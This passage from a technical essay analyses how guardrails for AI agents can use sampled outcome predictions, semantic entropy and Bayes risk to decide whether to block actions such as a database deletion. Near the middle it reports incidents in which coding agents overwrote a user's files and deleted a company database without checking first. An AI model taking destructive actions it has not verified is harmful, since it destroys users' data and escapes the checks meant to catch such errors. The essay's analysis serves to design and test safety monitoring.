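| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states added | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance in six of the eight tests with self-consistent errors. Because right answers sometimes vary and these errors by definition don't, the errors tend to have lower entropy and so rank as safer.

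Better models may not solve the problem of self-consistent errors, where all of a model's sampled answers agree and are wrong. Tan and colleagues tested two model families at sizes up to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the mistakes. These are older models answering short questions, so the shares may differ for current agents predicting the effects of their actions.

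Adding a second model helped because different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Wei and colleagues also found a benefit from pooling programs from different models. The classifiers in the table also need training answers labelled right or wrong, and access to the models' hidden states.

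*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some question sets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. To get more information from a single model, the paper uses a score based on logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so 10 and 8 give the same two probabilities as 3 and 1. This loses the overall level of the logits, which, when low, can be a sign that the model had little training on similar text.

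On questions where all samples fell into one cluster, semantic entropy was zero for every answer, so its AUROC was 0.5. The score based on logits reached 0.59 to 0.67, which is a weak signal for a guardrail and requires access to the model's logits.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes an agent that seems to have made a confident but wrong prediction about what its commands would do. According to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI failed to create a folder but went on to move his files as if the folder existed, overwriting all but one of them. Moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead give the file the folder's name, so that each new file replaces the one before it.

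Nobody sampled the agent's predictions at the time, but if the agent had already assumed that the folder existed, ten predictions would probably have agreed that the files would arrive safely. Sampling again varies the wording and sometimes the reasoning, but every sample starts from the same record of earlier steps, so a false belief in that record can carry over into all of them. Listing the contents of the disk would have exposed the mistake.

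Incident reports don't always show whether the samples would have agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* describes an agent that deleted a storage volume while working in a test environment at the company PocketOS. Asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. If its prediction had been sampled ten times, some samples might have differed, as in case (a), or all ten might have contained the same guess, as in case (d). The agent's explanation is weak evidence for either case because it was written after the deletion.

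### When samples disagree because the outcome is random

Samples can also disagree when the model understands the action perfectly, because the outcome itself is random. In one of the tests for *PlanU*, an agent stacks blocks and each action fails 20 per cent of the time. If a model's predictions matched this rate, their entropy would be 0.72 bits, the same as the decision entropy for the shop's deletion, but the model can't look up whether the next attempt to move a block will fail.

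Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, point out that when an agent simulates the future before it acts, variation among the simulated futures mixes uncertainty about the present state with randomness in what happens next. They propose letting the agent also query the world model's beliefs about the present, such as where a missing object might be. In their tests, this improved performance on tasks where the agent couldn't see everything. They wrote the world models by hand for each test, so the results show that accurate beliefs are useful but not how to obtain them.

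The two sources of disagreement can be estimated separately. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, divide the uncertainty of a prediction into a part that clarifying the input would remove, a part that a better model would remove, and a part that remains even with full information and a perfect model. For a single model, the calculation reduces to

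total entropy = average entropy once the missing fact is known + expected reduction from learning it

Vashurin and colleagues apply this to unclear questions, where the missing fact is what the user meant. They compare a model's answers under different clarifications. On 1,000 pairs of intact and deliberately damaged questions, the expected reduction identified the damaged ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.76 for the total. On a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the AUROC was 0.60 to 0.67 for the expected reduction and 0.52 to 0.53 for the total, which is hardly better than chance.

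A guardrail could use the same method for facts about the environment. For the shop, it would sample several predictions under each possible configuration of the foreign key. If the predictions agree within each configuration but differ between them, looking up the actual configuration will resolve the disagreement. If they still disagree when the configuration is fixed, the cause is something else, perhaps real randomness. This method takes more computation, and the designer has to know which fact to vary.

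Disagreement about a random outcome is still a good reason to stop if one of the possible outcomes is harmful, but stopping is unnecessary if all of them are acceptable. Suppose a system assigns each job at random to one of five identical servers, and the ten predictions name each server twice. If the server is one of the chosen variables, the state entropy is 2.32 bits, while the decision entropy is zero. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) makes a similar argument about language in general, that several answers with different meanings can all be adequate.

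A model's samples may also fail to reproduce real randomness. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) asked language models for 1,000 random positions on a grid, where every position should have been equally likely. No model came close to an even spread, though larger models were more accurate with only two possible results. If an action fails one time in five, a model that always outputs the most likely result would predict success in all ten samples. The entropy would be zero even if the model could give the correct failure rate when asked.

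### Outcomes that ten samples miss

Ten samples may not include an outcome even if the model gives it a nonzero probability. If that probability is p, the chance that none of the ten includes the outcome is (1 − p)¹⁰.

| Probability of the outcome | Chance that ten samples miss it |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent |

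So in case (d) the model may not be certain of state A. It might predict the loss of the orders 5 per cent of the time, in which case ten samples would more often than not include no such prediction. The guardrail would need 59 samples for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a car changing lanes with an unseen vehicle in its blind spot, where all the simulated futures may happen to be safe.

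Missing outcomes make the estimated entropy too low on average. If two clusters have true shares of 80 and 20 per cent, the true entropy is 0.72 bits, but estimates from ten samples average only 0.64. The bias usually grows with the number of possible clusters, so it tends to affect entailment most and decision equivalence least. McCabe and colleagues confirmed the effect on four sets of questions, using estimates from 100 samples as a stand-in for the true entropy. Weighting the clusters by the model's token probabilities didn't remove the bias.

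Clusters with a single member offer a clue to what is missing. If many samples are the only one of their kind, further samples would probably turn up new kinds. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The estimated coverage C, the share of the probability that belongs to clusters already seen, is

C = 1 − f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of single-member clusters and n the number of samples. A corrected entropy then replaces each share p with Cp, to leave room for unseen clusters, and divides each cluster's contribution by the estimated chance of seeing that cluster at all:

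H = −Σ Cp log₂(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ)

For the shop's predictions, the correction gives the following results.

| Criterion | Single-member clusters | Coverage | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional entailment | 2 | 0.8 | 2.52 | 3.08 |
| State equivalence | 0 | 1 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Decision equivalence | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The correction is largest for entailment because predictions 5 and 8 are each alone in their cluster. It changes nothing in case (d), where a single cluster of ten has a coverage of 1 and the entropy stays at zero. The formula therefore can't recover a rare outcome that doesn't appear in the samples.

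The formula also fails at the other extreme, when every sample is in its own cluster, because the estimated coverage is then zero and the corrected entropy is undefined. With ten samples, the uncorrected entropy in this case is 3.32 bits whether the model's predictions are spread over 200 meanings or a million.

McCabe and colleagues deal with this by estimating the number of possible meanings from the entailment model's graded probabilities, which still vary when its yes-or-no outputs put every answer in a separate cluster. With ten samples, their corrected entropy was closer to the 100-sample estimate than the uncorrected entropy was, for all five models on all four question sets. On biomedical questions, the average squared error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. The corrected entropy also detected wrong answers better than the uncorrected entropy, but the estimated number of meanings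 alone did better than both.

The correction for meanings the samples may have missed takes the judge's clusters as given. If the judge wrongly splits equivalent predictions, the entropy is already too high, and the false single-member clusters make the correction raise it further. A designer should therefore check the judge's splits before applying the correction.

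## Whether disagreement over harmless details warns of a harmful error

Cases (b) and (c) have the same ten predictions, so the predictions can't show which deletion will destroy orders. Over hundreds of actions, however, the predicted states might disagree more often before a harmful go than before a harmless one. If so, a guardrail should use the disagreement even when every prediction gets a go. If the states disagree equally often before both, using the disagreement would only cause interruptions.

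Every prediction in these cases leads to the decision "go", so the 1 bit of state entropy is all H(state given decision), the uncertainty about the state that remains once the decision is known. State equivalence keeps this disagreement as a possible warning, while decision equivalence discards it as noise.

### When the detail and the harm have the same cause

A model without information about how an action works has to guess at the details, and all its guesses may miss a harm for the same reason. In the shop, the foreign key's configuration determines both whether the database refuses the deletion and whether it deletes the linked orders. A model that predicts a refusal half the time evidently lacks information about that configuration. Its predictions may omit the loss of the orders only because refusals are more common in its training text, not because it has evidence against the loss.

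This argument depends on the harmless disagreement and the harmful error sharing a cause. If the predictions disagree about how much disk space the deletion will free, the disagreement comes from uncertainty about the size of the rows, which has no bearing on the orders. The leftover disagreement is therefore more likely to be a useful warning when the state variables depend on the same facts as the harm.

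Oh and colleagues want uncertainty scores for agents in general to cover every action and observation in a run, not only the final answer, and to be lower on average for runs that turn out better. Entropy suits this broad coverage because the entropy of a whole run is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each given the steps before it, and the final answer contributes only one term. But these are goals for a score, and they don't show that the other terms help to predict failure.

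A unanimous verdict may also be less reassuring when a model reasons at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. If outcome predictions behave the same way, more of the wrong "go" verdicts will be unanimous, and disagreement about the resulting state may be the only warning in the samples.

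### Details that vary for other reasons

A model that understands an action well enough can still predict different states for it. It may omit an effect from some predictions, the environment may be random, or the model may lack a fact that couldn't affect the verdict, such as the exact number of old sessions. Hoche and colleagues got better results by ignoring variation outside the question, which suggests that much of the variation in ordinary answers is of this harmless kind.

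*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of model outputs, treats diverging chains of reasoning as a sign of unreliability, but accepts programs with different code as long as they all produce the same correct result. Outcome prediction fits both cases, because the model has to reason about a mechanism but the guardrail uses only the result.

Even if disagreement is more common for harmful actions, most of the alarms it raises can be false. Suppose 1,000 actions get a unanimous decision to proceed, and 50 of them are harmful. The predicted states disagree for 60 per cent of the harmful actions and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70. A guardrail that flags every disagreement then raises 220 alarms, 30 justified and 190 false. A person who finds nothing wrong in about six out of seven checks may start approving flagged actions without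 looking, and would then miss the 30 harmful ones.

However, the alarm can trigger an automatic check instead of interrupting a person. Kumar and colleagues distinguish actions that advance a task from epistemic actions, which gather information about the present state. If disagreement about the state triggers a look-up of the foreign key's configuration, 190 unnecessary look-ups may be tolerable, even though 190 unnecessary interruptions would not be. This works only if the guardrail can determine from the disagreement which fact to look up.

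### What repeated runs of the same agent show

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested whether an agent that behaves differently from run to run is also more likely to be wrong. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions require combining facts from two passages. At each step, the agent could search for a document, retrieve its text or finish with an answer. The sequence of these actions in one run is called a path.

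| Model | Accuracy with at most 2 paths | Accuracy with 4 or more paths | Correlation of path count with accuracy, adjusted for difficulty | Best detector of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | −0.49 | Number of paths | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | −0.16 | Entropy of final answers | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.01 | Entropy of final answers | 0.62 |
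| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | −0.16 | Entropy of final answers | 0.71 |

The gap in accuracy is large, but part of it arises because hard questions produce both more paths and more errors. Mehta adjusted for this by using the average accuracy of all four models as a measure of each question's difficulty. The association remained for three models but disappeared for Claude, which was so often both consistent and right that there was little variation to explain. The adjustment may be too strong, since the average includes the accuracy of the model under test.

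The study doesn't settle the dispute, because Mehta did not test whether the number of paths predicts errors when the final answers agree. Runs that take different paths may reach different answers more often, and a score based on the answers would already detect that. The results give this explanation some support, since the entropy of the final answers was the best detector for three of the four models. Agreement on the second action alone predicted whether the majority answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60.

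However, when three runs gave the same answer, it was still wrong 12 to 13 per cent of the time for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, and 27 per cent of the time for Gemini. Counting the different paths the runs took would also have missed many errors. On 5.5 to 10 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, the majority answer was wrong even though the ten runs took at most two paths. These cases made up 61 per cent of Claude's errors and 25 per cent of Llama's.

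In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) also found that the models whose behaviour varied least were the most accurate at fixing software. Claude succeeded in 58 per cent of runs and GPT-5, which varied about twice as much, in 32 per cent. However, the study covers only ten tasks and compares different models, whereas a guardrail has to distinguish one model's good predictions from its bad ones.

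*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides the best evidence that details are harmless. Six models each carried out 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an e-mail, ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. For each model and task, Yagubyan measured how similar the order of the tools was across runs and, separately, how similar the arguments (the values the agent passed to the tools) were.

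In Yagubyan's study, the agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments more. Runs succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time where the order was most consistent and 61.2 per cent where it was less consistent. The consistency of the arguments correlated only weakly with success (0.12), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, because agents often wrote the same thing in different ways, such as "Alice" and "alice".

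That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The reported p-values imply about 75 data points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.34. This includes 0.32, the correlation that Yagubyan found for tool order and treated as a real effect.

The grading also made variation in arguments likely to look harmless, because it checked only a few key arguments and ignored differences in the rest. A run counted as correct if it used the required tools, passed these checks and gave a complete response. In one task, the e-mail had to go to Alice and mention 3 p.m., but the rest of its wording didn't matter.

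### When the answers match but the reasoning differs

Question answering is a closer parallel, because each sampled response contains a final answer, which corresponds to the verdict, and a chain of reasoning, which corresponds to the details. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives an example in which most samples answer "New York City" but for different reasons, many of them unsupported. Its method, RACE, combines disagreement in the reasoning, disagreement in the answers and how well the reasoning supports the answers. Even if the combined score detects errors well, we can't tell from that alone which part is responsible.

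In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reasoning from that of the final answer. They took ten responses per question from each of five models on four benchmarks, replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. They then tested whether detection methods could still identify the questions that the model had originally got wrong. A normalised form of semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50, which is chance level, in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

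Their own method, TRACT, uses only features of the reasoning, such as how often the model hedges, how the length of its steps changes and whether different samples use the same words. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.84, with a median of about 0.68, and exceeded 0.50 in 19 of the 20 combinations. RACE was much less stable. For one model on graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.24 when the researchers overwrote the answers and 0.59 when they deleted them.

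These results show that reasoning can contain signs of error that the answers don't. But the researchers overwrote the answers to make them match, instead of finding questions on which the model had agreed with itself. If a model had reached five different answers, its reasoning would still differ. TRACT also includes features unrelated to disagreement. Used alone, the group of features that mostly compares vocabulary between samples had an AUROC of 0.80 on mathematics and 0.68 on science, but the words in the last steps of a calculation may reveal the original answer.

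Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, come closer to a test with naturally matching answers. They drew five solutions to each problem and had the same model pick the better solution in enough pairs to rank all five. They repeated this five times with different pairs. In their example, all five solutions give the same wrong answer, but the solution ranked first in one ranking is last in another. Answer entropy is zero, while the changing rankings suggest that the model can't identify which solution is sound.

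The results of Chaudhury and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well unstable rankings detect unanimous errors. They call a question unreliable if at least one of the five answers is wrong. If the answers differ, at least one must be wrong, so answer entropy already identifies those questions. The rankings can therefore help only where all five answers match.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, answer entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.816. Each unanimous error ties with the reliable questions, and a tie counts as half, so unanimous errors must have made up 2 × (1 − 0.816), or about 37 per cent, of the unreliable questions. Adding the instability of the rankings raised the AUROC by 0.027. On the unanimous questions alone, its AUROC was therefore about

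0.5 + 0.027/0.368 = 0.57

The same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.60 across the five models. The calculation assumes that the researchers' program recognised every pair of matching answers. On this evidence, instability beneath a unanimous answer is a weak warning of error.

When a single ranking spread its preference over several solutions, the answers were more likely to be right, perhaps because the problem had several good solutions. On HotpotQA, the signal disappeared because the model had almost no preference among its solutions. Adding the rankings there lowered Claude's score for choosing which questions to answer from 0.839 to 0.742. A signal that works for one kind of task therefore may not work for predicting deletions.

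Other experiments suggest that disagreement among answers can disappear when models reason. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.899 for the version that answers directly and 0.492 for the version that reasons first. For the reasoning version, the entropy of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.786. Reasoning length did almost as well, at 0.776, so the entropy of the reasoning may mostly reflect how hard the question was.

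A measure of overall text similarity can miss opposite conclusions. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two chains of reasoning were 96 per cent as similar to each other as chains that led to the same answer. In one example, both contained the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer and differed only in the conclusion. A guardrail that checks for remaining disagreement should therefore extract and compare specific values, such as whether the database accepts the deletion, instead of measuring how similar the texts are overall.

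### An experiment on unanimous verdicts

None of these studies measured whether disagreement about an action's resulting state predicts a wrong verdict when all the verdicts agree. An experiment could measure this in five steps.

1. For each of several hundred actions, a model fills in ten prediction forms that list the state variables. A program applies the decision rule to each form, and the researchers keep only the actions for which all ten verdicts agree.
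2. The researchers run every remaining action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, including the actions that got a no-go. They apply the decision rule to the real result to find out which verdicts were wrong.
3. They calculate H(state given decision) for each action and its AUROC for separating wrong verdicts from right ones. Gos and no-gos need separate results, because a wrong go causes harm and a wrong no-go only blocks useful work.
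4. They repeat the comparison within each kind of action, such as deletions or e-mails. Otherwise the entropy might appear to predict errors only because deletions are both harder to predict and more often harmful.
5. They run each action several times from the same starting state. If the real results vary, some of the disagreement among the predictions reflects randomness, and the researchers can analyse those actions separately.

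The experiment needs enough errors to give a clear result. If 5 per cent of unanimous "go" decisions are wrong, 800 of them would include about 40 errors. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.60 would then have a margin of error of about 0.1 in either direction, so it could barely be distinguished from chance. A smaller experiment that found no effect would have the same weakness as Yagubyan's result for arguments.

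The researchers could also examine why the wrong go decisions were unanimous. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a suitable method, which groups wrong solutions to mathematics problems by final answer and has a language model judge whether each pair in a group contains the same logical error. For outcome predictions, the judge would compare the mistaken beliefs behind the go decisions. If all ten predictions share a false belief, such as that no order refers to an old session, their disagreement about other details probably has a different cause. If they depend on different guesses about the foreign key, the disagreement and the error both come from not knowing its configuration.

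An AUROC near 0.5 with a narrow margin of error would support decision equivalence, because a guardrail that reacted to the leftover disagreement would interrupt people without catching more errors. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 within each kind of action would support keeping the information that state equivalence preserves. The guardrail could use separate scores, asking a person when the decision entropy is high and looking up more facts when H(state given decision) passes its own threshold.

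The effect might also appear only when the researchers pool all kinds of action. The kind of action would then be the real predictor, and a rule that requires a look-up before every deletion would work as well without any sampling. Or the effect might come from a few variables. If disagreement about whether the database accepts a statement predicts lost orders, but disagreement about row counts doesn't, the designer should keep the first variable and drop the second. The clusters would then be finer than under decision equivalence and coarser than under full state equivalence.

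The AUROC could also fall below 0.5, which would mean that leftover disagreement tends to be higher when the model is right. Tan and colleagues found that right answers often varied more than unanimous errors did, and a model that predicts a database's behavior well may likewise describe more of the ways a deletion could go. An alarm based on leftover disagreement would then mostly stop the actions whose outcomes the model predicts best.

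## Counting decisions or weighing their costs

Under decision equivalence, the entropy is the same whether wrongly going ahead costs the shop a little or a lot. Some researchers who agree that the decision is what matters would therefore replace entropy with expected loss. The guardrail uses the samples to estimate the probability of each outcome, calculates the expected loss of each available action and takes the action with the lowest. That lowest expected loss, called the Bayes risk, can also serve as the measure of uncertainty.

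### One harmful prediction in ten

Suppose blocking a safe deletion costs the shop 1, because someone has to approve it later, and losing the linked orders costs 50. Running a safe deletion and blocking a harmful one cost nothing. If p is the probability that the deletion destroys the orders, the expected cost is 50p for running it and 1 − p for blocking it. Blocking is better when 1 − p < 50p, which means p exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The threshold is the cost of a needless block divided by the sum of the two costs, as in the college example from Yamin and colleagues.

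Now suppose that one of ten predictions includes the loss of the orders, so the estimate of p is 0.1. Nine of the verdicts are go and one is no-go. But a go has an expected loss of 5 and a no-go only 0.9, so the guardrail should block the deletion even though it is probably safe.

| p | Entropy in bits | Expected loss of go | Expected loss of no-go | Bayes risk | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
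| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | go |
| 1/51 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | either |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no-go |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no-go |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no-go |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 45 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no-go |

The ten predictions in the running example, with two no-gos, correspond to the row for 0.2.

Between p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit while Bayes risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the two scores rank these cases in opposite order. The guardrail blocks both deletions, but the block is needless nine times out of ten in the first case and only half the time in the second. Bayes risk peaks where blocking and allowing have equal expected loss, and entropy there is only 0.14 bits, well below the 1 bit it reaches when the verdicts split evenly.

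Which ranking is better depends on what the score is for. Entropy gives the right order for finding majority verdicts that are likely to be wrong, since the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time at p = 0.1 and half the time at p = 0.5. Bayes risk gives the right order for finding the cases where a further check would reduce loss the most. A correct verdict has zero loss in this example, so the Bayes risk equals the average reduction in loss from learning the truth before deciding.

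The guardrail should ask a person when the Bayes risk exceeds the cost of asking. If that cost is 0.3 and the person is always right, the guardrail should ask when p is between 0.006 and 0.7. It should run the deletion when p is below that range and block it without asking when p is above it. No entropy threshold can reproduce this range, because entropy is the same for p and 1 − p.

If both mistakes cost 1, the Bayes risk is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It rises and falls with the entropy, so the two scores rank any set of actions identically. With two verdicts, the choice of score therefore affects the ranking only when the costs are unequal.

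Weighing losses can also account for harm that grows gradually. In the earlier example with a limit of 4,000 sessions, predictions split evenly around the limit had 1 bit of entropy. Suppose the loss from allowing the action is the number of deleted sessions divided by 4,000, and the loss from blocking it is 1. If half the predictions are 3,950 sessions and half are 4,050, a wrong verdict adds a loss of only 0.0125. Counting only this avoidable loss, the Bayes risk is about 0.006, so hardly any check would be worthwhile.

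With ten samples, the two approaches differ less in practice than they appear to in the table. One no-go gives an estimate of 0.1, far above 1/51, so weighing the costs blocks the deletion if any sample is a no-go. An entropy threshold below 0.47 bits would also block it after one no-go. The approaches can lead to different decisions if the entropy threshold is higher or the costs are closer together. If losing the orders cost only 3, for example, the guardrail would need at least three no-gos in ten to block the deletion.

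### When no sample predicts harm

If all ten predictions call for a go, the estimate of p is zero, and so are the entropy and the Bayes risk, although the samples may have missed a rare outcome. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which the chance that n draws all miss the loss, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten clean draws give a bound of about 26 per cent, 13 times the threshold for blocking. The guardrail needs 152 clean draws to bring the bound below that threshold, 1/51. It needs more when the possible loss is larger, about 3,000 if losing the orders cost 1,000.

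A 95 per cent bound is stricter than expected loss requires, because expected loss depends on the average of the plausible values of p, not the highest. If every value of p seemed equally likely before sampling, the average after n clean draws is 1/(n + 2). After ten clean draws this is 1/12, so a guardrail with this starting assumption would block every deletion it judged on ten samples. It would need 50 clean draws to get below the 1/51 threshold. With only ten samples, the starting assumption can matter more than the predictions. If the designer started instead from the record of similar actions, and harm had been rare, far fewer clean draws would be enough.

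These numbers all concern the model's predicted probability of harm, not the real one, and taking more draws only measures that prediction more precisely. A model that wrongly predicts that no order refers to an old session could produce 152 clean draws, or 10,000, before a deletion that is certain to destroy orders.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, separates these two kinds of probability with a medical example. A model might give the phrases "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 when the prompt is reworded. Grouping the phrases gives 0.60 both times. This is the probability that the model writes something urgent, while the probability that the patient's condition is urgent might be 0.51. To estimate the second from the first, the designer has to compare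 the model's probabilities with a reliable reference on separate cases.

Dixon tested two language models on economic texts and on simulations with known probabilities. A fitted correction was found to recover the reference probabilities on new cases and was mostly stable under paraphrase, but the order of the evidence still made a difference. Even a small shift in p from such effects can reverse the decision of a guardrail with a threshold of 2 per cent.

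### A utility in place of an equivalence criterion

Wang and Holmes offer a framework in which the designer doesn't have to choose an equivalence criterion at all. The designer specifies a utility S(y′, y), the value of giving the response y′ when the right response is y. The system picks the y′ with the highest average utility over the sampled y. The loss r is the negative of the utility, scaled or shifted as convenient, and the uncertainty is the Bayes risk:

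R = min over y′ of E[r(y′, y)]

Bidirectional entailment is the special case in which the loss is 0 if the two texts entail each other and 1 if they don't. State and decision equivalence are also special cases, with a loss of 0 if the two outcomes are equivalent and 1 if they aren't. Four different losses give the following results for the shop's ten predictions.

| Loss | Best response | Bayes risk |
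|---|---|---|
| 1 unless the two texts entail each other | Any prediction from a cluster of two | 0.8 |
| 1 unless the states match | State A | 0.5 |
| 1 unless the verdicts match | Go | 0.2 |
| 1 for a needless block, 50 for lost orders | No-go | 0.8 |

A utility can also give no weight to the choice of supporting facts, which answers the objection that Wang and Holmes raised against entailment.

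Entropy is itself a Bayes risk. When the response is a set of probabilities and the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happens, the lowest expected loss is the entropy in bits. A designer who uses entropy has therefore also chosen a loss, one suited to a forecaster who announces probabilities. Under this loss, an event that was given a probability of 10 per cent carries the same penalty when it happens, whether it wipes out every order or produces a harmless error message. A guardrail instead lets an action run or blocks it, so the losses it faces are the consequences of those two choices.

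Wang and Holmes add that the score should match how the system acts. Suppose a guardrail draws a single prediction and follows it. At p = 0.1, it chooses go with probability 0.9, for an expected loss of 5, and no-go with probability 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.9. Its overall expected loss is 4.59, about five times the Bayes risk of 0.9 that it could achieve by acting on all the samples.

In the same framework, the value of information is the reducible uncertainty, which is the present Bayes risk minus the Bayes risk expected after learning more. In the shop's example, with p = 0.2, the Bayes risk is 0.8. If the foreign key's configuration settles whether the orders survive, looking it up reduces the risk to zero, so the look-up is worth doing if it adds no more than 0.8 to the expected loss. Counting the old sessions has no value because it would leave the risk at 0.8.

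Wang and Holmes tested reducible uncertainty on translation from English into Kurdish and Tamil. Their system could translate a sentence after seeing four examples or, at greater expense, 128. With two GPT models, using 128 examples for the sentences with the most reducible uncertainty improved quality more than using them for randomly chosen sentences. Choosing by total Bayes risk didn't always beat random choice, because total risk includes uncertainty that more examples can't reduce. The gains were smaller for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose expected quality differed most from its actual quality.

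### Whether the predicted losses come true

A Bayes risk of 0.5 has its stated meaning only if such cases really lose 0.5 on average. Wang and Holmes turn this into a test. They group cases by their Bayes risk s, calculate the average real loss f(s) in each group, and average the gap:

calibration error = E|f(s) − s|

Suppose the model gave p = 0.01 to each of 100 deletions in the shop. The guardrail lets them all run, with an expected loss of 0.5 each. If exactly one deletion destroys orders, the average real loss is also 0.5. If four do, the average is 2, so the model was overconfident. The real rate of 4 per cent is above the threshold of 1/51 (about 2 per cent), so the guardrail should have blocked all 100. Rates of harm this low are hard to measure without known results for hundreds of actions, including blocked ones.

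On five sets of questions, Wang and Holmes estimated the Bayes risk from ten samples, using a language model to rate how consistent the answers were. This score was generally better calibrated than two methods that ask the model for its confidence, except on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

All the scores could be overconfident on questions with low uncertainty, which is a particular problem for a guardrail because it lets low-uncertainty actions through. Wang and Holmes also warn that Bayes risk won't always outperform simpler scores in practice, especially if the model is severely miscalibrated. This warning matters more when one wrong decision is worse than the other, because an error of two or three percentage points in p can then turn a justified block into a go.

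### Distances between outcomes

A loss of 0 or 1 penalizes every wrong prediction equally. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) instead use graded losses in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*. A program or language model maps each response to a structure that suits the task, such as a label, a set of answers or a graph of relations, and the loss is a distance that measures how much two structures differ. The Bayes risk is the smallest average distance that any structure can have to those of the sampled responses.

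The best structure may be one that was never sampled. If the structures are sets, and the distance is the number of items on which two sets differ, the best set contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. In the shop, the items are changes to the database. "Old sessions gone" appears in seven of the ten predictions and "linked orders gone" in two, so the best set, state A, contains only the first. Three samples differ from it on the sessions and two on the orders, so the Bayes risk is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Dividing by the number of variables gives 0.25, the same as the DSDE score for state A.

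A true distance is the same in both directions, so under one, failing to predict a loss of orders can't be 50 times worse than wrongly predicting one. The framework also permits loss functions that aren't distances, and the theorem Tomov and colleagues prove holds for those too.

The theorem is that the Bayes risk never exceeds the expected loss, under the model's distribution, of the truly right answer. To prove it, let ℓ* be the right answer and let ℓ stand for an answer drawn from the model. The Bayes risk is the minimum of the expected loss over all possible answers a, and ℓ* is one of them. A minimum can't be greater than any of the values it is taken over, so

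min over a of E[d(a, ℓ)] ≤ E[d(ℓ*, ℓ)]

The right-hand side measures how far the model's distribution is from the truth, which we can't calculate without knowing ℓ*. We can calculate the left-hand side, the Bayes risk, from the samples alone. If it is high, the model's distribution must be at least that far from the right answer.

A low Bayes risk is no guarantee, because it is only a lower limit. In case (d), all ten predictions describe state A, but the deletion leads to state C. The Bayes risk is zero, while the right answer differs from every sample on one item and so has an expected loss of 1. With the shop's costs, the Bayes risk is again zero, and blocking, the right action, has an expected loss of 1 under the model's distribution. The guardrail chooses go, whose actual loss is 50, and the theorem puts no limit on that loss.

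A high Bayes risk doesn't prove that the chosen answer is wrong either. The shop's ten predictions have a Bayes risk of 0.5 with state A as the best answer, and state A may still be what happens. The theorem establishes that the model put probability on outcomes other than the true one.

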